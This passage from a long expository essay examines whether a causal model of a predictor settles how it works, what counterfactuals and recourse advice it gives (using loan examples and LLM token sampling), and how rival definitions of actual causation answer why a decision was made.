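If we allow only linear recodings, the theorem no longer applies, and in the Pythia experiment the algorithm came close to a perfect fit only once the model had learned the task, as we would expect of a good test. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Sutter and colleagues say the Pythia result inclines them towards the linear view, but they can't justify this formally. Restricting the recodings wouldn't leave us with a single explanation anyway, because Méloux and colleagues found their thousands of explanations without any recoding of this kind.

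A better requirement is that the recoding should work on inputs it wasn't trained on. This would exclude lookup tables and the recoding that failed with new names. But it leaves open how different the new inputs should be. The non-linear recodings in the same experiments worked on new test sentences when the names were familiar.

Researchers could also add criteria. Méloux and colleagues consider preferring the sparsest circuit, but in their experiments this didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to include a justification for whatever it leaves out. In the network that computes XOR twice, this would rule out both half-circuits, since each leaves out units that affect the total.

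Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without naming the algorithm. They change parts that don't matter to the task and compare the models' internal activations. In one test they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. Their similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. The method could save work, because someone who understands a small model could apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way. But it measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's, so it too depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation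 relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that omitting it led to absurd results.

Or we could accept that there are several good explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks may be similar. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network is enough if that is all they want, as long as they stay within the range of the tests. But two explanations that agree on every tested swap can disagree about others, and an auditor may care most about the untested ones.

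Karimi could reply, as with attribution, that the SCM gives a definite answer once the question is precise. If we specify an algorithm, an alignment, a translation and a set of interventions, the SCM determines whether the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, which makes it useful for rejecting false explanations. But a person who wants to know how a network works doesn't have an algorithm and an alignment in mind, and finding them is most of what that person wants from an explanation.

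### Are single neurons the right variables?

The choice would be easier if the units themselves were meaningful, because we could use the SCM's own variables without recoding them. For years most researchers thought this was hopeless, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained second models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

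In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, and blames this on flaws in the model's architecture and on weak tools. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, reports that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

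Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are still spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

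One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. The neuron has two unrelated functions if we describe it by what activates it, but only one if we describe it by what it contributes. It adds the word "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Both descriptions are true of the same equation. Shone and Dunlap give good reasons to prefer the second, but those reasons concern what we want to explain, and they aren't in the SCM.

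The findings still support Karimi's case. If most neurons have a describable job, the true predictor SCM is closer to a readable explanation than most researchers thought, and an analyst has a principled reason to reject elaborate recodings. But the findings don't narrow the options to a single interpretation. Méloux and colleagues gave each gate a single neuron in their circuit search and still found hundreds of interpretations per circuit. They used toy networks with three neurons in a layer, so the numbers may not carry over, but the result shows that choosing neurons as the variables doesn't by itself determine what the neurons are doing together.

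Someone who can read each neuron still has to work out what many of them do together. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8 per cent of neurons in the chosen parts of one language model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number it needs is about twenty times as high.

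Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in unexpected situations. A description of a neuron that fits ordinary text may not hold in those situations. This is the same problem the auditor has, and having the weights helps only if someone thinks of the right inputs to try.

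Single neurons already work well enough for some uses that don't require a full account of how a model works. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text, and found them generally better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found neurons about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

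Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now puts more emphasis on work that can help with safety soon, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, and on describing what models do at different levels of abstraction. Although the team has every weight of the models it studies, it chooses the level of description according to what it needs to find out.

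## What the decision would have been if things had been different

A refused applicant is more likely to ask whether the decision would have been different if something about them had been different (Q6) than how the predictor works inside, which they rarely need to know. For example, the first lender approves only high earners, so it refused the applicant with no degree and a low income (E = 0, I = 0). That applicant might ask whether having a degree would have changed the decision.

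The application would have been approved if the applicant had had a degree, as we found earlier by abduction, action and prediction. We infer from the application that U_I = 0, and with U_I kept at 0, a degree leads to a high income and an approval. We can use the same steps for a change to the form alone, do(E* = 1), where E* and I* are the form's entries for degree and income.

| | Degree E | Income I | Degree on form E* | Income on form I* | Decision |
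|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| do(E = 1), the person has a degree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| do(E* = 1), the form lists a degree | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |

Both answers are correct, since one is about the person and the other is about the form. Karimi words Q6 as a question about a different input, which fits the form. But he also places "How can I change my loan rejection?" in this group, and someone who asks that is asking about their life. A lender that told this applicant "a degree would have made no difference" would be right about its software but would be giving bad advice.

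### Why the exact equations matter

We can be certain that this applicant would have got the loan only because we know the income equation. Suppose we replace it with one that uses two independent factors, A and B, with P(A = 1) = 0.8 and P(B = 1) = 0.2:

I = A if E = 1, and I = B if E = 0

A determines whether someone would earn well with a degree, and B whether they would earn well without one. As before, 80 per cent of graduates and 20 per cent of non-graduates have high incomes, so the lender's files look the same. If everyone were given a degree, 80 per cent would still be approved, and if no one had a degree, 20 per cent would be. Interventions on income also have the same results in both models, because income doesn't affect education in either. No survey or experiment on these variables could tell the two models apart.

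The two models give different answers for our applicant, though. A low income without a degree implies that B = 0 but doesn't change the probability that A = 1, which is still 0.8. The chance that a degree would have led to approval is therefore 0.8 in the new model, compared with 1 in the original.

We can see why by sorting people according to how a degree affects their income.

| Effect of a degree on income | Original model | Two-factor model |
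|---|---|---|
| Raises it from low to high | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Lowers it from high to low | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| None, always high | 0 | 0.16 |
| None, always low | 0 | 0.16 |

Experiments reveal only two totals: 80 per cent of people would earn well with a degree (first and third rows), and 20 per cent would earn well without one (second and third rows). Many other splits have the same totals. The quantity our applicant wants, which Wu and Wang call the probability of sufficient causation, can therefore be anything from 0.75 to 1. It is 0.75 if a degree never lowers anyone's income, an assumption known as monotonicity. The 20 per cent who earn well without a degree would then also earn well with one, so a degree would help 60 per cent of people, which is three quarters of the 80 per cent who earn little without one.

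Two such models can disagree by as much as we like. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which X1 and X2 are 0 or 1, and a hidden number U3 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. When X1 and X2 are equal, a third variable X3 takes the value U3 in one model and K − U3 in the other. Since K − U3 is equally likely to be any of these numbers too, the two models agree on all observations and interventions. But suppose that X1 and X2 differed in one case, and we can tell from the facts that U3 was 0. If X1 had equalled X2, X3 would have been 0 according to the first model and K according to the second.

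In other cases, the facts show only that U3 was more than 0, so even the true equations give a range of possible values for X3. This matters for Karimi's theorem because Definition 4.1 requires the correct outcome for a specific context u, and in his proof he says we infer u from the facts. In the two-factor model we can't, because the application fits both A = 0 and A = 1. The true SCM determines the probability, 0.8, but not whether this applicant would have got the loan. For that we would also need to know the applicant's value of A, which isn't part of the model.

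### What a language model would have written

Nobody has to guess a language model's equation, because it is part of a program. The network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A second program, the sampler, then uses random numbers to pick one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) treats this process as an SCM in which the random numbers are exogenous. To find out what the model would have written if an earlier word had been different, they change the word and run the model again with the same random numbers.

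The result depends on how the sampler uses those numbers. Here are two ways to do it:

- Inverse transform sampling lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, in a fixed order, and gives each a length equal to its probability. It draws one random number and picks the token at that point.
- Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate random number for each token, from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It adds each number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

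Both samplers pick each token with exactly the probability the network assigns to it. Suppose a model has described a car as "blue", and changing an earlier word would have changed the probabilities as follows.

| Token | Original probability | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| blue | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| green | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Under inverse transform sampling, "blue" originally covers the numbers from 0.4 to 0.6, so the random number was in that range. After the change, everything above 0.4 belongs to "green", so the model would have written "green". Under Gumbel-max sampling, "blue" originally had the highest total. The change makes "blue" and "green" each 1.5 times as likely, which adds the same amount to both totals, and it lowers the total for "red", so the model would still have written "blue". Each sampler gives a certain answer, and the two answers differ,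 but nobody could tell from the model's outputs which sampler it uses.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the same point in general terms in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Token probabilities are enough to answer observational and interventional questions, but a counterfactual question requires the exact sampling mechanism. They chose the Gumbel version of this mechanism partly because psychologists and economists have long used similar models of how people choose.

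Chatzi and colleagues chose this sampler for a property called counterfactual stability. It switches from the original token to another only if the change multiplies the other token's probability by a larger factor than the original's. They tested the method on two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when they used new random numbers. When they reused the original ones, it stayed the same until the captain sighted the island, but the change of name alone then led to a happy ending, in which she wished for her lost love and got him back.

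They also ran a larger test with 2,000 prompts from real conversations. They replaced one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, then generated the rest both with the original random numbers and with new ones. For both models, reusing the numbers gave texts closer to the originals. This is partly because the Gumbel method always raises the probability of the token that actually occurred, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out. When Chatzi and colleagues repeated the test on Llama with inverse transform sampling, reusing the numbers still kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones did, but less close than with Gumbel-max.

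In another experiment, they asked the models to invent census records and then changed each person's sex. The men and women Llama invented had the same median income. But most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Comparing the medians would have missed this. The number of people whose income would have changed depends on the sampler, but the average change in income does not, since it is an interventional quantity.

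Often nobody has kept the random numbers used to generate a text. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore work backwards from the finished text, drawing only random numbers that would have produced it. They used this method to check whether edits to a model have side effects. One edit changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL, an older language model. In a sentence saying that Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308, the edited model would have replaced him with Pope Hadrian and changed the date to 1108. They also tested the edit on 500 texts that began with the opening words of random Wikipedia sentences, where the Louvre was unlikely to come up. Although this was the most precise type of edit they tested, it still changed the text by roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

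Developers who want to know what an edit did to a particular text need a counterfactual of this kind. Someone who wonders what a chatbot would have replied to a politer question probably only wants to know how it tends to answer polite questions, and the token probabilities are enough for that.

### Advice on reversing a decision

For an applicant, the main use of Q6 is to find out what to do next. Researchers call advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision algorithmic recourse. A common method starts from a counterfactual explanation, the nearest record that would get a different decision:

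minimise distance(x, applicant's record), subject to h(x) ≠ h(applicant's record)

Here h is the predictor. For our refused non-graduate, this gives the same record with a high income. The resulting advice is to earn more, with no explanation of how. It would never be to get a degree, because changing the degree entry alone doesn't change the decision.

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues propose searching over actions instead:

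minimise cost(action), subject to h(record after the action) ≠ h(applicant's record)

They find the record after the action by abduction, action and prediction, so it includes the action's consequences. In their earlier example of the applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank, the nearest successful record has $5,000 more in the bank. A $10,000 raise leads to a record further away, because savings rise too. But the applicant has to work only for the raise, and they calculate that this takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the bank balance, measuring each change against the usual range of salaries or balances.

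Advice based on the nearest record can also fail completely. Suppose a farming team learns that its rice would yield more at a higher altitude, with everything else unchanged. Moving uphill also lowers the temperature, by about 1°C per 100 metres in the paper's example, so the yield may not improve. The paper proves that, in general, changing only the features that differ from the nearest record is sure to produce that record only if those features don't affect any others.

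With the true SCM, the lowest-effort action never requires more effort than a feasible action copied from the nearest record, because the search includes that action too. Karimi and colleagues used German credit data to measure how much effort this might save. A 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the predictor rated him as risky. The nearest successful record belonged to a 38-year-old, so he would have had to wait six years to match it. The action found by the search was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. This took 42 per cent less effort by their metric. Across 50 people rated as risky, following the nearest record took on average 39 per cent more effort with one type of predictor and 65 per cent more with another. But Karimi and colleagues had estimated the causal equations by linear regression and treated them as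 true, so these savings are real only if those equations are right.

### When the equations are wrong

In their paper on imperfect causal knowledge, Karimi and colleagues prove that without the true structural equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action will work if it affects other features, whatever data they have. The two income equations show why. An adviser who believed the original equation would promise our applicant a loan if they got a degree. If the two-factor equation were true, that promise would fail for one such applicant in five.

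They measured how often this kind of failure happens in simulations, where they knew the true SCM and could check the advice against it. One simulation had seven variables, including age, education, income, savings and the size of the loan. They gave each method the graph of which variables affect which, but most methods had to estimate the equations from data. These are the results for a simple linear predictor, with cost as a percentage of the features' ranges.

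| Basis of the advice | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Estimated linear equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| Estimated flexible curves | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many possible equations, with a safety margin | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people, true equations | 93% | 22.0 |
| Average effect on similar people, estimated | 94% | 23.7 |

The linear equations may have been only slightly wrong, even though their advice worked just 19 per cent of the time. The advice that requires the least effort takes applicants only just past the threshold, so a small error is probably enough to leave them short of it. With two more complex predictors, the same linear equations gave advice that worked 80 and 94 per cent of the time. The safety margin explains much of why averaging over many equations did so well, but it required about 14 per cent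 more effort from applicants.

If we average over people who match the applicant on everything the action can't affect, we don't need to know how each individual would respond. In the lending example, a degree affects income, so this method ignores our applicant's low income and predicts approval with probability 0.8. That probability is correct for people in general under both income equations, but under the original model a degree is certain to lead to approval for this applicant.

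### Costs, feasible actions and time

Even with the true SCM, an adviser needs a cost function, which isn't part of the model. Waiting a year to borrow less may suit one person, while another needs the full amount now and would rather find a guarantor. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by how much each feature changes, which is convenient but treats a year of waiting and a smaller loan as if everyone valued them the same way.

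The adviser also needs the list of possible actions mentioned earlier. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues point out that an SCM also doesn't determine what form an action takes or how many variables it changes. For example, people can get older but not younger, and they can improve a credit score only by changing other things, such as their savings. Finding a better job may change both income and length of employment.

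Whether an action sets a variable or adds to it can change the result. Suppose the applicant with $25,000 in the bank gets a $5,000 raise and a $2,500 gift from their parents. If we model the gift as setting the balance to $27,500, we delete the savings equation, and the applicant's score is $80,000 + 5 × $27,500 = $217,500, which is below the $225,000 threshold. But a gift doesn't stop people from saving. If we add it to the balance and keep the equation, the raise contributes another $1,500, the balance reaches $29,000, and the score is exactly $225,000. Both calculations use the same SCM, so we need to know how gifts affect saving to choose between them.

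Recourse also differs from Q6 in that it concerns what will happen rather than what would have happened. For our applicant, the two have the same answer only if U_I stays at 0. That is a reasonable assumption if U_I describes something lasting, such as whether the applicant's parents own a firm. If it describes the state of the job market, it may change before the applicant graduates. If it is redrawn by then, the chance of approval falls from 1 to 0.8, even under the original equation.

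*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. We can use abduction to recover the random influences that have already affected someone, but not those still to come. So we can work out a person's future counterfactual exactly only if the exogenous factors don't vary at all. If conditions are also getting worse, advice that was enough at first can fall short later. In the paper's simulations, advice from existing methods, even those that allow for some error, failed more often as the trend grew stronger. The paper's own method does better by first forecasting how the applicant's features will change, but it needs a good estimate of how the world is changing.

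The lender may also change the predictor. Suppose that while our applicant is at university, the lender starts to require three years of continuous employment as well as a high income. The applicant then graduates and finds a well-paid job, but the lender still refuses the loan. The SCM was correct on the day of the first refusal, but it doesn't include how the lender chooses its rules.

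## Why this decision was made

Q5 is the question of why the predictor made a particular decision. Karimi defines a good answer as one that gives the correct counterfactual outcomes, so anyone who can answer Q6 can also answer Q5. We can test this on a case where we know every counterfactual outcome.

Another lender refuses anyone who has a low income (L = 1) or has missed a payment (P = 1). Its rule is R = L OR P, where R = 1 means refusal. One applicant has both problems, and neither problem affects the other.

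| Low income | Missed payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse (what happened) |
| No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | No | Approve |

The applicant wants to know whether the reason was the income, the missed payment or both. Two people who agree on every row of this table can still give different answers.

### Rival definitions of a cause

An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case. Courts often look for one with the "but for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The lender would have refused our applicant for either the low income or the missed payment alone. Neither problem passes the test, because the other would still have led to a refusal, so the refusal seems to have no cause.

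According to Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, there are hundreds of papers that propose or criticise definitions of actual causation. One of the most prominent definitions is by Halpern and Pearl. In its 2005 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: We can divide the endogenous variables into a group Z, which contains X and the path from X to the outcome, and a group W, which contains the rest. We can then choose values x′ and w such that:
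  - (a) if we set X to x′ and W to w, the outcome does not happen;
  - (b) if X keeps its actual value, the outcome still happens, whether we set all, some or none of W to w, and even if we hold any of the variables in Z at their actual values.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2(a) is a but-for test that lets us change other things first, and AC2(b) limits what we may change. To test the low income, we put the missed payment in W and suppose it never happened. The lender would then approve if the income were high, which satisfies (a). It would refuse if the income were low, whether or not the payment was missed, which satisfies (b). So the low income is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the missed payment. The two together are not a cause, because the pair isn't minimal.

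Halpern later simplified AC2, and Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use the modified version:

- Modified AC2: There is a set W of other variables such that, if we hold W at its actual values and set X to x′, the outcome does not happen.

The missed payment did happen, so we can no longer assume it didn't when we test whether the low income alone is a cause. With the missed payment, the lender refuses at any income, so the low income alone is not a cause. The missed payment alone is not a cause either. The lender approves if we change both, but not if we change only one, so the cause is the two together.

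| Candidate | But-for test | 2005 definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Missed payment | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Both together | Not considered | Not a cause | Cause |

Halpern and Pass prefer the modified definition because it is the simplest to state, is the easiest to work with and generalises naturally. These are good mathematical reasons, but they don't show that the applicant should hear about the pair. An applicant who hears only that a low income caused the refusal may find a better-paid job, apply again and get another refusal. But it is also true, and useful to know, that a low income was enough for a refusal on its own.

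Sometimes a more detailed model settles the matter. Suppose the lender's program checks income first, and checks payments only if the income is high enough:

A = L (refusal at the income check)

B = P AND NOT A (refusal at the payment check)

R = A OR B

This program makes the same decisions as before, but it never checked our applicant's payments, so B = 0. If we hold B at 0 and give the applicant a high income, the lender approves. By the modified definition, the low income is therefore a cause on its own, and the missed payment isn't part of any cause. The 2005 definition gives the same result. The missed payment could matter only if the applicant had a high income. AC2(b) would then require the lender to refuse even with B held at 0, but the lender would approve. Halpern and Pass use a similar example from the philosopher David Lewis. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's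 gets there first, so we say Suzy broke it, although Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

This supports Karimi, since the true predictor SCM includes the order of the checks. But a program that evaluates both conditions at once has no such order, and the definitions still disagree about that program.

### The forest fire and the antidote

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that no definition based only on the equations can match people's judgments. They compare two stories. In one, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. In the other, an assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway, and the victim drinks it and survives.

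Fire = lightning OR match

Survival = no poison OR antidote

The two equations have the same form, and in each story both conditions on the right-hand side hold. Most people would call the match a cause of the fire but wouldn't call the antidote a cause of the survival, because there was no poison to neutralise. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values has to treat the match and the antidote alike. Each is a cause under the 2005 definition and part of a cause under the modified definition.

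Lenders' rules can have this form too. Suppose a lender approves an application if there is no fraud alert or if the applicant sends proof of identity. Someone with no fraud alert sends proof anyway and gets the loan. The equation for this rule has the same form as the one used to refuse our applicant, but few people would say the proof of identity was why the lender approved the loan.

Halpern had already concluded from such cases that there must be more to causality than the structural equations. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2012), Halpern and Hitchcock write that relations of actual causation cannot simply be "read off" a causal model. If they are right, and if a "why" question is a request for actual causes, the equations are not enough to answer Q5.

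### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to add to the model a ranking of worlds from more to less normal, where a world is one setting of the endogenous variables. "Normal" can mean usual, morally right, permitted by the rules or working as designed. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, meaning that neither is more normal than the other and they aren't equally normal.

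They then add a requirement to AC2(a) of the 2005 definition. The world in which the outcome does not happen, which they call the witness, must be at least as normal as the actual world. They base this on psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's observation that people imagining how an event might not have happened tend to change its unusual features rather than its routine ones. In an example from Halpern, someone who leaves work at 5:30 usually gets home at 6:00, but one day bad traffic delays them until 6:10. Leaving at 5:20 might also have prevented the delay, but we blame the unusual traffic.

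Halpern and Hitchcock compare two worlds variable by variable. One world is more normal than the other if at least one of its variables has a more typical value and none has a less typical one. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them.

| | Forest fire | Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world | Lightning, match, fire | No poison, antidote, survival |
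| Witness | No lightning, no match, no fire | Poison, no antidote, death |
| Witness compared with actual world | More normal | Incomparable |
| Result | Lightning and match are both causes | Antidote is not a cause |

Poison and antidotes are both unusual in coffee. The witness is more typical than the actual world because it has no antidote, but less typical because it has poison. The antidote therefore isn't a cause of the victim's survival. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it isn't a cause either, and the survival has no cause in this model. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive, but "because nobody poisoned the coffee" seems a good explanation.

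The ranking also makes some causes better than others, depending on how normal their witnesses are. Halpern and Hitchcock use this to explain the results of an experiment by Knobe and Fraser. In the experiment's story, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, although both usually do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later no pen is left to write down an important message. There would have been no problem if either had left a pen, so both pass the but-for test. Participants rated their agreement that each person had caused the problem on a scale from −3 to 3, and the average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

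Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7 and got averages of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant had done the same thing in both stories.

The ranking works less well for our refused applicant. If low incomes and missed payments are both unusual, each is a cause. But if most of this lender's applicants have low incomes, the witness, an applicant with a high income and no missed payment, has a less typical income than our applicant and a more typical payment record. The two worlds are then incomparable, so neither the low income nor the missed payment is a cause. The other applicants' low incomes have left the refusal without an explanation. We could avoid this by treating a missed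 payment as the more serious departure from normality, but then we would be choosing the ranking to get the answer we wanted.

Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which ranking is right because they want a framework that can represent different opinions, which people can then defend or criticise. For example, a neighbour doesn't water someone's flowers in hot weather, and the flowers die. Some philosophers say the neighbour's failure was a cause, some deny it, and others say it depends on whether the neighbour had promised to water them. They all accept the same equation, by which the flowers die if it is hot and nobody waters them, so Halpern and Hitchcock represent each opinion by a different ranking.

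### Can we do without the ranking?

One reply is that the antidote model leaves something out. Halpern and Hitchcock mention this themselves, and call it arguably the better solution. We add a variable N for whether the antidote neutralises any poison:

N = poison AND antidote

Survival = no poison OR N

In the actual case, N = 0. The antidote could matter only if there were poison in the coffee, and AC2(b) would then require the victim to survive with N held at 0. The victim would die instead. So we can conclude without a ranking that the absence of poison is a cause and the antidote isn't.

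However, the same problem can return in a richer model. Suppose two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. One puts an antidote in the drink, and the other adds poison only after the antidote is in. Most people don't think this antidote saved the victim. Now suppose an assassin poisons a drink, and a backup assassin would have poisoned it if the first had not. We do think the first assassin caused the death. Yet the equations match again, because in both stories an act guarantees the result but also removes something else that would have guaranteed it. In the first story that is the absence of poison, and in the second it is the backup's poison.

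Karimi could answer that these are toy models, and that the true SCM would contain enough detail to separate any two cases that people judge differently. Nobody has shown this, and the pen example makes it doubtful, because the same people take the same pens whether or not professors have permission.

A better reply for Karimi is that his SCM includes P(U) as well as the variables and equations that make up Halpern and Hitchcock's models. We can use P(U) to calculate how rare poison or lightning is, so if "normal" means "usual", much of the ranking is already in the SCM. We would still have to decide whether to compare an applicant with everyone or only with this lender's other applicants. P(U) also doesn't include rules or morals, which matter in the story of the pens because professors and assistants both usually took them.

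Others object that normality has nothing to do with causation, only with which causes people choose to mention. John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right to single one out. Lewis called singling one out "invidious discrimination". On this view the oxygen in the air is as much a cause of a fire as the match is. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations describe the objective part of causation, while the notion of an actual cause is useful because it is selective, for instance when we want to know who is responsible or what to put right. They think the disagreement is only about where to draw the line between causation and the selection of causes. Where the line is hardly matters to the refused applicant, because somebody has to select the causes either way, and the equations don't determine which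 ones.

We could also select nothing and tell the applicant, "You had a low income and a missed payment. Either was enough for a refusal, so you would have to fix both." This follows from the equation alone and is more helpful than any entry in the table of definitions. I think it is the right answer here, but it works because there are only two conditions. If the form had 30 boxes, we would need a principle for shortening the list of counterfactuals.

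### Explanations that guide action

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) decides what an explanation should include by asking what someone could safely do with it. He adapts the earlier loan example, in which salary plus five times savings must reach $225,000, so that savings equal an initial deposit plus 30 per cent of salary. Someone with a salary of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 has savings of $40,000, which is enough for the loan. If we tell them that their salary and deposit were sufficient, they may conclude that they don't need such high savings, spend $20,000 and fail to get the loan.

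Beckers therefore defines a sufficient explanation as a set of values, X = x, and a set of variables, N, that nobody may interfere with. N always includes the outcome. The explanation holds if setting X to x determines the value of every variable in N, whatever happens to the remaining variables. In this example, X is the salary and deposit, and N includes the savings. A good explanation has nothing unnecessary in X or N.

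He defines two more kinds of explanation from this one:

- In a counterfactual explanation, x is sufficient for the actual outcome and some other value x′ would have been sufficient for a different outcome. The same variables stay protected in both cases, and some other variables may be held at their actual values.
- An actual cause is part of a good sufficient explanation that would fail, or become more complicated, if we put x′ in place of x.

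For our refused applicant, a low income is sufficient for refusal and a high income isn't, so having a low income rather than a high one is an actual cause. The same is true of the missed payment. But the counterfactual explanation is the two together, because only changing both guarantees approval. The actual causes match the 2005 definition, and Beckers proves that his good counterfactual explanations match the modified one. So the 2005 definition is useful for finding which facts were enough for the refusal, and the modified one for finding which would have to change to reverse it.

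Beckers defines an actual cause relative to a contrast, x rather than x′. In his example, a loan applicant has savings of $125,000 and a salary of $250,000, which is enough for approval on its own. A salary of $200,000 would not be enough without savings, so earning $250,000 rather than $200,000 is an actual cause of the approval, even though the applicant, with those savings, would have got the loan on either salary. Knowing this is useful to someone who is thinking of changing jobs and spending their savings. Earning $250,000 rather than $230,000 is not a cause, because $230,000 would also be enough on its own.

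To use these definitions, we need to supply the contrast, the variables to hold fixed and the variables to protect. The SCM then determines whether an explanation is valid. Often several are valid, and the best one depends on the person. For example, "A $10,000 raise would be enough if you keep saving as you do now" is a good explanation for someone who can keep saving, but not for someone about to start supporting a parent.

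Beckers also assumes that the inputs fully determine whatever they affect. Our main lending example doesn't fit this assumption, because income depends on U_I as well as education. He leaves probabilistic versions to future work. Since he uses no ranking of worlds, the needless antidote still counts as a cause in the model without N.

### Compared with what?

Why-questions usually also contrast one outcome with another. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller recalls the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

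Miller defines contrastive causes for structural models and illustrates them with a program that identifies small animals by their features. To explain why the program classified a picture as a bee, we would have to list the six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, stinger and four wings, because changing any of these would change the output. To explain why it classified the picture as a bee rather than a fly, we need only mention the stinger and the number of wings, since flies share the other features. Miller also covers questions that compare two real cases, such as why the program classified one picture as a bee and another as a fly.

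A contrast often shortens an explanation, but it can't be used to identify which problem was the reason for our applicant's refusal. The only alternative to refusal is approval, and everyone the lender approves has neither problem, so our applicant differs from all of them in both respects.

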